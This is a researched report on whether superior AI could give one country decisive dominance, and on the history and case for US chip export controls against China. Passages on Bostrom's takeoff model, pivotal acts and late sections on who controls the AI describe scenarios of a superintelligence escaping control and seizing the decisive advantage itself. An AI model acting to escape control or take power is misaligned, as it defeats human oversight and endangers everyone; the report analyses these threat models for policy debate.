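# Whether AI can give one country a decisive strategic advantage, and the case for export controls on AI chips

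## The argument in outline

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Officials and some AI companies have given several reasons, the most ambitious of which is that the country with the strongest AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase in 2014, and the idea now influences much of Washington's thinking about China. If such an advantage is a real possibility, few policies matter more than who gets the chips; otherwise, the case for the controls depends on whether their smaller benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

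*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a decisive strategic advantage as a position that gives one actor military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. The blogger pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* offers a definition that is easier to check, under which the holder must have the ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. Better AI test scores fall far short of that, as does a weapon that no government would ever fire. But the holder need not fight a war, since a credible threat or an enforceable treaty might be enough.

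A related term, the pivotal act, means a single step taken with powerful AI that permanently changes the strategic situation. It is one thing the holder of a decisive strategic advantage might do with that position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the term while looking for ways to prevent catastrophe, and Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, reserves it for good outcomes. Using a limited AI to prevent any hostile superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) from arising would count, but curing cancer would not, because AI development would continue as before.

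In this report, compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. The model gap is the number of months by which one country's best models trail the other's, and the applied gap is the difference in what the two countries can do with AI in their economies, armies and laboratories. FDD (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes export controls as laws and regulations that restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and information abroad, or to certain foreigners at home. The report uses "hawk" neutrally to mean someone who favours tight restrictions on China's access to AI technology.

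### Why governments control chips

Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, but the argument focuses on chips because they are easier to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the standard reasons. Large collections of chips are hard to hide because they fill big buildings and use a lot of power. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed, and very few firms can make them. Each of the other inputs falls short on at least one of these points, algorithms most of all. Anyone can easily copy a published method, and in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A trained model is also easier to copy or steal than a warehouse of hardware, which creates a problem for the hawks' case, discussed later.

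Several stages of the AI chip supply chain depend on only a few companies. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, with Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei designing most of the rest. Most of these companies rely on one manufacturer, TSMC, which operates mainly in Taiwan, to make their chips. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The finest circuit patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds.

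Much of this chain lies outside the United States, so American controls depend on allies. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, Hudson Institute fellow David Feith (2026) credits coordination with the Dutch since 2019 for keeping EUV machines out of China. He also complains that Dutch and Japanese firms still sell China other chipmaking tools.

### Four links

The hawks' argument, in its strongest form, has four links:

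1. Export controls limit how much compute China has.
2. With less compute, Chinese developers build their best models later, or build weaker ones.
3. That model gap becomes an applied gap in military, economic and scientific power.
4. The leader can make the applied gap last.

The conclusion that controls can secure lasting dominance depends on all four claims, but weaker conclusions depend on fewer. For example, someone can consistently accept that controls hold back Chinese models while doubting that any lead in AI could be permanent.

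### From controls to compute

A Chinese company that wants advanced compute can buy foreign chips legally, smuggle them, rent them in another country or use Chinese chips. Export controls work to the extent that they block legal purchases and the other three options don't replace the lost compute.

Domestic production has not made up the shortfall so far. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the fullest recent case for controls and the work of a leading American AI company, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China also gets chips through smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of 2022, were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's computing power. Companies in China can also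 get around the controls by renting chips that stay in another country, such as Malaysia. The Biden administration restricted such remote access in its final days, as Feith recounts, but the Trump administration undid the restriction. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a new rule. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect after 90 days and requires licences for advanced chips bound for overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms.

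This link fails if China can smuggle or rent most of the computing power the controls withhold, if Washington licenses large sales, or if Chinese factories catch up. Critics add that the controls make China catch up faster. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls. His examples count against the view that China would have stayed dependent if left alone, but they don't show that the controls add no urgency.

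### From compute to models

Researchers have found that a basic measure of model performance improves smoothly, as a power law, when developers increase model size, data and training compute together. These "scaling laws" are less reliable for predicting when a model will master a particular task. Developers also use compute to run experiments, so Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips compounds into an advantage in algorithms.

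A rough calculation gives the delay that a shortage might cause. Training compute for notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023. If that pace continues in two countries and one has *R* times the other's compute, the country with less reaches a training run of any given size about 6 × log₂ *R* months later. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which implies a delay of about 21 months.

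The calculation assumes that both countries devote the same share of their chips to their largest training run and that their methods are equally good. Either assumption could be wrong. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that national totals are the wrong measure, because China can keep up if just one laboratory has enough chips in one place. Harithas estimates that China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 processors. He expects this approach to fail once a single model takes millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. As for methods, a follower can use published research or train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

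Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, and the two sides draw opposite conclusions from this. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society essay, Alvin Graylin points out that by some estimates the gap shrank while the controls tightened. He concludes that denying China compute cannot preserve the gap, which implies that compute matters less than the hawks suppose. Anthropic replies that Chinese laboratories kept up through talent, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation, so in its view compute matters a great deal and China has been getting it despite the controls. Closing off the smuggling, rental and distillation would test the two explanations by showing whether the gap widens, but so far these routes remain open.

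### From models to power

Anthropic claims that if a new model could, for example, find software vulnerabilities or coordinate drone swarms, a government could field it in "weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they took a long time to spread through economies and armies. Electricity took decades to transform militaries, and mattered most in communications, transport and logistics rather than in eye-catching weapons.

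Slow adoption changes the applied gap only if one country is slower than the other. If the leader takes a year longer than its rival to put a new model into service, a six-month lead in models becomes a six-month lag in using them. Graylin thinks something like this could happen to the United States, where military certification of a model can take over 12 months. Ding, who is also a critic of the hawks, thinks instead that China is the slower adopter, and notes that its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If Ding is right, the applied gap could end up wider than the model gap.

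Cyber operations are the hawks' best case, since software needs no factory and little retraining. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that finds and combines software flaws unaided. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, Beijing would have had first use of it. Graylin answers that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well. But OpenAI is also American and well supplied with chips, so its success is little evidence of how long China would have needed to match it.

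More chips can also make a country more powerful without giving it better models. Most AI compute goes to running models rather than training them. If two countries have identical models, the one with more chips can run more copies for work such as intelligence analysis or drug research. So someone who believes that China will always match American models within weeks could still think that export controls limit its power.

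### From power to lasting dominance

Arguments that a lead could last usually rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. In Amadori and colleagues' summary of this view, progress speeds up once human researchers no longer limit its speed, and even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then develops weapons that could disarm its rivals with little damage to itself, such as cyberattacks that disable their nuclear arsenals or defences that stop their missiles. With these weapons, it could forbid other countries to build advanced AI.

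A short lead in AI can be worth much more when progress is faster. If AI capability doubles every year, a country six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. But faster progress does not make the lead permanent, because a rival that reaches the same stage six months later gets the same acceleration. For the lead to last, either something else, such as a shortage of chips, has to hold the rival back, or the leader has to use its temporary advantage to stop the rival.

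A decisive advantage would be hard to achieve. The leader would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, which in pimpale's account means that the victim must be unable or unwilling to strike back, or that retaliation must do too little damage to matter. Meanwhile, the leader's secrets could leak, rivals who saw the danger coming could sabotage its data centres, and it could lose control of its own AI. The nearest precedent, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, gives little reason to expect a lasting advantage, since it ended after four years. Some senior officers argued for a preventive war while the Soviet Union could not retaliate effectively, but President Eisenhower rejected the idea.

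Anthropic accepts only part of this argument. It hopes for a "durable lead" but denies that the competition has a point at which one side has conclusively won.

### Who believes what

Several reasons for export controls hold even if the last step of the argument is wrong. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wants to keep advanced AI from the Chinese military, which would be worth doing even if the benefit lasted only a few years. Anthropic fears automated repression and hacking, and thinks a comfortable lead would give American companies time to test their models properly. Graylin, who doubts nearly every step of the argument for dominance, grants that some controls might gain time in a direct conflict. Belief in a decisive advantage still affects how much risk and harm from the controls seem acceptable. Ding points out that if AI takes a decade or more to change national power, the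 benefits of the controls look smaller and the risk of pushing China to build its own chip industry looks larger.

The dispute has four main camps, though some people belong to more than one.

- Those who expect a decisive lead think that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI could dominate the others, or, in the phrase Harithas uses for the planners' view, begin a "hundred-year dynasty".
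- Those who want controls for other reasons, among them the denial of military technology and the limiting of repression, do not need to believe that any lead will last.
- Those who would sell chips want the world's AI to keep running on American technology, as RealClearMarkets' *Export Controls Risk Forfeiting the AI Race* (2026) urges, and some of them warn, in CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, that controls throw away leverage over China.
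- Those who think the race itself is the danger expect that whoever builds superintelligence in a hurry is likely to lose control of it, with possible human extinction as the result, whichever country gets there first.

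## 2014 to 2022: The idea of a decisive lead and of a pivotal act

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether one AI project, run by a company, a government or a small group of researchers, could get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. The book is not about rivalry between the United States and China. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination". A project that used this advantage to suppress all competitors would create what he calls a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a democracy, a tyranny, an AI, or a set of self-enforcing global rules.

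### The length of the takeoff and the length of the lead

Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff, which is the time an AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the leading project's lead over the next one. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the lead is several months, the leader finishes before anyone else has started. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets far enough ahead to dominate.

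To gauge how long a lead was likely to last, Bostrom looked at how quickly the United States and the Soviet Union matched each other in six technologies that both thought important. The gaps are approximate.

| Technology | First to have it | Months until the other superpower followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 |
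| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 |
| Missile with several independent warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that leads of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But there are only six cases, and none of the gaps is between four months and three years. Three are four months or less, and the other three are at least three years. All six technologies also required a lot of new physical equipment. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be closer to AI, and a government can keep those secret for years. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key encryption by the early 1970s, before academics published them in 1976 and 1978.

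The comparison is harder when the takeoff lasts about as long as the lead. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which the leader starts six months before its rival. Each project needs nine months to reach the "crossover", the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than all outside researchers do, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches superintelligence in month 12, while its rival reaches the crossover in month 15 and superintelligence in month 18. Bostrom thinks the leader could use the six months when it alone has superintelligence to disable its competitors.

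The leader is still only six months ahead at the end, but six months of progress is worth much more after the crossover. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as

dI/dt = O / R

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the "optimisation power" (the skill and effort that go into improving it) and *R* is its "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). Before the crossover, people supply most of *O*. Afterwards the system supplies most of it, so every improvement speeds up the next one. In one version of the model, *R* falls as the system gets smarter, and people's constant effort, *c*, doubles its intelligence every 18 months. Once the system's own contribution counts as well, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I) × I. The first doubling after the crossover then takes 7.5 months, and the system becomes a thousand times as capable in just under 18. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration.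 The equation gives infinite intelligence at month 18, and a real system would hit physical limits first.

### What a six-month lead is worth

A simpler illustration assumes a constant doubling time. If capability doubles every *d* months, a project *L* months ahead is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival. For a six-month lead, this formula gives the earlier figures of about 1.4 (2^0.5) with yearly doubling and 64 (2^6) with monthly doubling. Doubling every two months gives 8 (2^3). With yearly doubling, a project would need a six-year lead to be 64 times as capable.

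Under Bostrom's equation, growth starts slowly and then speeds up. Suppose two projects follow it six months apart, with equal outside help. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is about 1.3 times as capable as its rival, and a year later it is 2.3 times as capable. Less than six months after that, when the leader's capability has grown a thousandfold, it is about 260 times as capable as its rival.

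These numbers are based on the assumption that each project works alone. In practice ideas leak and followers imitate, which reduces *L*. Bostrom compares the leader to a cyclist riding into a headwind while the others shelter behind. But he thinks a project that falls too far behind loses this benefit, because it no longer understands the leader's advances or lacks the equipment to use them. An AI project might also leak less than a human organisation, since an AI's components have no careers of their own and competitors cannot poach or bribe them.

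The calculation also leaves out physical bottlenecks. Software can improve at electronic speed, but Bostrom expects growth to be slower when it depends on building things, such as computers. If progress needs new chip factories, capability may never double every month.

Finally, the ratio measures capability, which is different from power. It isn't clear what "64 times as capable" would mean. Bostrom himself remarks that if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. Turning knowledge into weapons also takes time. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), points out that German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody exploded a bomb until July 1945. Wu adds that a rival only needs to become strong enough to resist the leader, which usually takes less time than matching it. Nuclear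 weapons make resistance easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive advantage in that period, or been able to get one, and he uses the example to ask whether the holder of such an advantage would use it.

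People at the time proposed two ways to make the US nuclear monopoly permanent. The first was to build up the arsenal, threaten to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme, and do so if necessary. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The second was to trade the monopoly for an international system of control. The United States tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under a United Nations agency. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that a great power caught cheating could not block its own punishment. Stalin refused because he saw that the Soviet Union and its allies would be outvoted.

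The United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Soviet spies had penetrated the American project, and Bostrom notes that laggards in such races often also benefit from published information. Merely showing that an invention works encourages others to try, and fear of falling behind makes them try harder. Secrecy could slow the Soviet programme, but preserving the American monopoly would have required force or an agreement.

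Whether force would have worked is unclear. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) online reading group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant argued that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its few weapons, built more while the Soviet Union was off balance, and dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently lost much of its territory, most of its manufacturing and much of its army to Germany, and had recovered. They added that it had a good air force and air defences, that the Americans had no missiles that could get past them, and that losing some cities might only have pushed it to overrun the rest of Europe. The reply seems right about the first year or two, when the United States had few bombs. It is weaker for a longer monopoly with a larger stockpile, which the United States never had.

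Bostrom gives several reasons why the holder of such an advantage might not use it. States rarely gamble everything on a chance of getting much more. Leaders are unsure how an unprecedented and irreversible act will turn out. A group that seizes power also has to worry that a smaller group within it will do the same. For example, if 60 people out of 100 can disenfranchise the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can disenfranchise the other 25. Finally, conquering the world by nuclear war would have done almost unthinkable human and moral harm.

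Better technology could remove the last of these obstacles. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, with no deaths and almost no damage, and thinks it would find a first strike much more tempting. American restraint in the 1940s is therefore weak evidence about what a country would do with such a weapon. It is better evidence about what a country would do if it led in AI but its rivals could still hurt it badly, and that kind of lead is much easier to reach.

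The precedent also depends on who is racing. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thinks it mattered a great deal that the United States got the bomb before Nazi Germany or Japan. He is less sure that coming second, or even third or fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War.

### If progress is gradual

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but he doubts that the jump will be so fast. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He therefore expects that everyone will be using very useful AI, and that it will have transformed the economy, before superintelligence arrives. Christiano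 still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano's objection is partly about size. In Grace's reading group, he considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and at 10,000 times it would produce only a modest fraction of world output. Long before then, someone would probably confiscate its assets. He allowed an exception if AI research suddenly turned out to be worth far more than anyone had realised. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then end up with 90%, but only if markets and governments were slow to notice.

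In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, accepted that takeoff would be gradual but argued that one project could still dominate. He started from Christiano's description of the future as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He argued that at several points in the last 300 years, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He put the chance that a single project would be able to take over at 30% or more.

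Kokotajlo argued that one project could take the lead even though no single project will produce more new ideas than the rest of the world combined. Each project can use everyone's public discoveries plus those it keeps private, so the project with the most private discoveries is ahead, even if it produces only a small part of the world's research. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and skilled people. But Britain had to guard a whole economy for decades, whereas an AI project might only need to guard one organisation for a few years. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

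Christiano was not convinced that a company would benefit from keeping its technology to itself. A company that sells its technology earns money to buy computers and develop more technology. If AI is already making the economy grow very fast, a company that refuses to sell will soon be poor compared with companies that sell.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo identified a different mistake in his own argument, which was that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 100 ideas that nobody else has. If its rivals gain ten ideas a year, they need ten years to catch up. If AI makes everyone's research ten times faster, they need only one year, even though the project's lead in ideas is the same size.

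In the doubling example, the jump from a 1.4-fold advantage to a 64-fold one assumes that the lead stays at six months while progress speeds up. Kokotajlo's model allows this if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. He compares such projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most progress is public, and the leader's stock of private ideas stays about the same size, then the lead *L* shrinks in proportion to the doubling time *d*, and the leader remains about 1.4 times as capable. The leader's benefit from faster progress therefore depends on how much of that progress it makes in private.

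Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he did not give up the idea. He guessed that if a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, it could probably dominate. That would require good security, but he later told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated the companies.

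### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky also considered short leads, but saw them as a deadline rather than an opportunity. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone unless its builders solve very hard technical problems. Even if one careful laboratory solves them, its lead will be short, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. Two years after the first developer gains the ability to destroy the world, perhaps five others will have it too. If the careful laboratory builds a safe AI and stops there, one of the others will build an unsafe one. The laboratory therefore has to perform a "pivotal act", which means using its AI to prevent this while it is still ahead.

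His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors that most AI developers use. He says he doesn't advocate this, and uses the example because every real option he knows of is politically unmentionable. It is a deliberate overestimate of how much an AI would have to do. Burning the existing chips wouldn't be enough, since factories would make more. He later said the act would count as pivotal if it also stopped anyone from building new systems with more than one networked GPU.

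Many people have looked for a milder pivotal act, one weak enough that the AI performing it could not be dangerous but strong enough to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky thinks no such act exists. If a weak tool were enough, people could do the job now. They can't, because the other developers are about as capable and don't want to be stopped. Using a language model to improve public debate might be good, but it would not stop a determined laboratory six months later. An AI that could stop one would be powerful enough to do terrible damage if it went wrong, so its builders would have to make it safe first.

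Arbital defines pivotal acts as actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry says the definition is deliberately strict, because people are tempted to claim that whatever they already work on is pivotal by some indirect route. It compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace appears. The aces are superintelligences, with red ones good and black ones catastrophic. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, and so would a card that permanently stopped the dealing before a black ace appeared. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

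One act that would qualify as pivotal is copying fifty human researchers into software and running them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they could do a century of work on AI safety in less than four days. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would not qualify, because it would not help make AI safe. Arbital lists a unified world government that monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case. The Baruch Plan proposed something similar for nuclear weapons.

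People did not always use "pivotal act" as defined. The term originally covered catastrophes as well as good outcomes, and Arbital narrowed it in late 2021. According to the essay *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term became common in 2020 and 2021, and most people seem to have picked up its meaning from context without reading the Arbital entry.

### The case against acting alone

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that no laboratory should plan to shut down the others by force, for example by hacking into their systems to destroy their data or sending out tiny robots to wreck their hardware. His main objection was that such a plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. Companies and governments that learn of it have good reason to distrust the laboratory, and its rivals have good reason to work faster. Staff who are preparing to coerce outsiders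 may also find it harder to trust one another. Critch wanted many institutions to share the work of detecting and containing dangerous AI, including AI that escapes onto the internet or that a reckless country builds.

Yudkowsky answered that this was obviously impossible. He said that if Critch thought the world's institutions could do it, Critch should first get them to ban gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous), since such a ban ought to be much easier.

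Yudkowsky's scepticism about institutions is reasonable, but his own plan also has a political problem. When a critic asked what would stop the nearest government from arresting the team and confiscating its AI, Yudkowsky conceded that he couldn't see a realistic way for a laboratory to get into the necessary position, even if it had solved the technical problems. His best suggestion was an emergency pact between Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Singapore. The critic doubted that a small state could hold on to the AI when any major power would want to take it. Sabotage is also hard to do thoroughly. The Stuxnet computer worm, one of the most sophisticated cyberattacks ever, destroyed perhaps a tenth of Iran's centrifuges, while a pivotal act would have to disable practically every competitor, including any with offline backups.

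### From projects to countries

These difficulties suggest that only a major government could take or use a decisive lead. Bostrom thought that, in any case, governments would probably nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and that powerful ones might try to steal or destroy projects elsewhere.

Some of Christiano's objections don't apply to a government, which is already large and doesn't have to sell its technology to pay for developing more. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could tax an economy that was booming on publicly available AI and spend the money on a secret project. Christiano had agreed in 2019 that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that faster progress would shorten the time this took. He doubted only that a company could do it.

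Leaks are still a problem in the national version, and may be a worse one. Kokotajlo's argument depended on a single organisation keeping its discoveries to itself, but a national lead belongs to several competing companies that publish some of their work, hire from one another and sell access to their models. Chips matter so much to the argument partly because a rival who steals an idea can use it at once, but only if it has the computers to run it on. A leading country also has to contend with states rather than companies, and these have armies and nuclear weapons and might sabotage its projects before they succeed.

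The purpose changes even more, because a pivotal act is meant to stop everyone from building dangerous AI, and Yudkowsky's test does not depend on which country ends up ahead. If the United States gets twelve months ahead of China and both keep building stronger systems, the danger continues and no pivotal act has taken place. Kokotajlo likewise hoped that a group with a decisive lead would help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects rather than take over the world. The United States could use a lead this way, but it would have to accept limits on American developers too, which is not what most people mean by winning.

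Those who want the United States to win rarely use Bostrom's term. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of "robust military superiority", while the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead in AGI that sustains itself because the leader deploys its AI widely and reinvests the gains. Such a lead is easier to imagine than a disarming strike, and it depends much more on how quickly a country puts its AI to use.

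The national version also assumes that the winning country keeps control of the AI it builds. In Bostrom's book, the AI itself may end up with the decisive advantage, and it would have no domestic opposition and might not share a government's aversion to risk. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect a country to dominate through superintelligence generally believe the operators will be able to control the system. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy, but if the superintelligence escaped control, it could be at the top instead.

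## 2018 to January 2025: How Washington came to restrict AI chips

American chip controls began as part of a broad effort to keep China behind in technology, and became mainly an AI policy only in 2022. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the period, dates American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. Technology companies soon used the fear to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones.

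The first restrictions, under the first Trump administration, targeted particular companies, above all the telecoms firm Huawei, and had little to do with AI. In 2018 the administration also began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, writes in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that SMIC would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019.

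The United States had also restricted technology exports during the Cold War, when it and its partners ran a committee called CoCom to keep advanced military technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom relied on each member to police its own firms, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes how Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machines.

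In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress and led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, reported that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition. It recommended more research funding, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The commission warned that if China overtook the United States in chips, it would have the advantage in every kind of warfare. That argument doesn't depend on AI reaching human level.

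### The argument inside the Biden administration

The fullest account of what happened next is *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study that draws on interviews with former officials. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, created a technology directorate on the National Security Council (NSC). Its senior director, Tarun Chhabra, came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had been working on proposals for chip controls. Chris McGuire, who had worked for Schmidt's commission, helped identify the points in the supply chain where controls would have the most effect.

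The directorate settled on its approach by the summer of 2021. Its members expected AI to improve rapidly as developers used more compute, so they thought small early restrictions would have large effects later. They had an initial plan by the end of the year, but getting it through the government took until October 2022.

The Treasury was the main opponent of the controls, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo shared some of its doubts. Treasury officials thought China would catch up whatever Washington did. They wanted China to depend on American technology so that the United States would have leverage in later negotiations over AI. Cutting China off, they thought, might produce a rival that was nearly as capable and no longer dependent. The NSC replied that Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American technology. Miller made the same point in the Noahpinion interview *Chris Miller,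 historian and author of "Chip War"*. He said Chinese leaders had been calling for self-sufficiency since at least 2014 and spending billions of dollars a year on it. The controls therefore didn't create the goal, but they could still have made Chinese policy more effective. Miller had not seen anyone explain how.

The Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy supported the NSC, and Biden agreed with them. Chivvis reports that Biden thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. China's angry response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 also made the decision easier, and one official said it "enabled us to pull the trigger".

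On 26 August 2022 the government privately told Nvidia that it could no longer sell its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia without permission. Three weeks later, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan said that the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, and that this was no longer enough. He said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

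The older policy, which officials called "n minus 2", makes sense if a customer needs the newest chip to do something useful, but less so for AI training, where a developer can link many chips together. Chivvis says officials worried that China could gather enough older chips to match the computing power of advanced ones, and that it would accept the extra cost and electricity use. Chhabra later defended the change, telling Jordan Schneider in *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that CoCom had never meant to keep the Soviet Union only two generations behind. He said the idea became popular only after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no great rival.

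### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export control system, issued the main rule on 7 October 2022. It requires a licence to send certain advanced chips, or computers that contain them, to China. It also restricts goods for Chinese supercomputers and for factories that make advanced chips.

The factory controls cover three kinds of chip. They apply to plants in China that make

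- logic chips with modern three-dimensional transistors at the "14 or 16 nanometre" generation or better,
- working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch, a measure of how fine the circuits are, of 18 nanometres or less, and
- flash storage with at least 128 layers.

Officials presume they will refuse the licence if a Chinese company owns the plant, but they judge foreign-owned plants case by case. Americans also need permission to help such plants develop or produce advanced chips, wherever the equipment comes from.

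The rule covers many foreign-made chips whose production relies on American technology, as well as goods made in the United States. TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so a rule limited to American-made goods would have been easy to avoid. McGuire told Sebastian Mallaby in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that Washington can claim authority over the output of any advanced chip factory because none can do without American tools or software. The Trump administration had used this method in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC. The Biden administration applied it to all of China, but only for certain types of chip.

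The Entity List restricts sales to named customers rather than sales of particular products. Once the Commerce Department puts a company on the list, suppliers need a licence to sell it goods that fall under American export rules. In October 2022 the department extended the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods sold to 28 listed Chinese organisations, and in December 2024 it added many more companies from across China's chip industry to the list.

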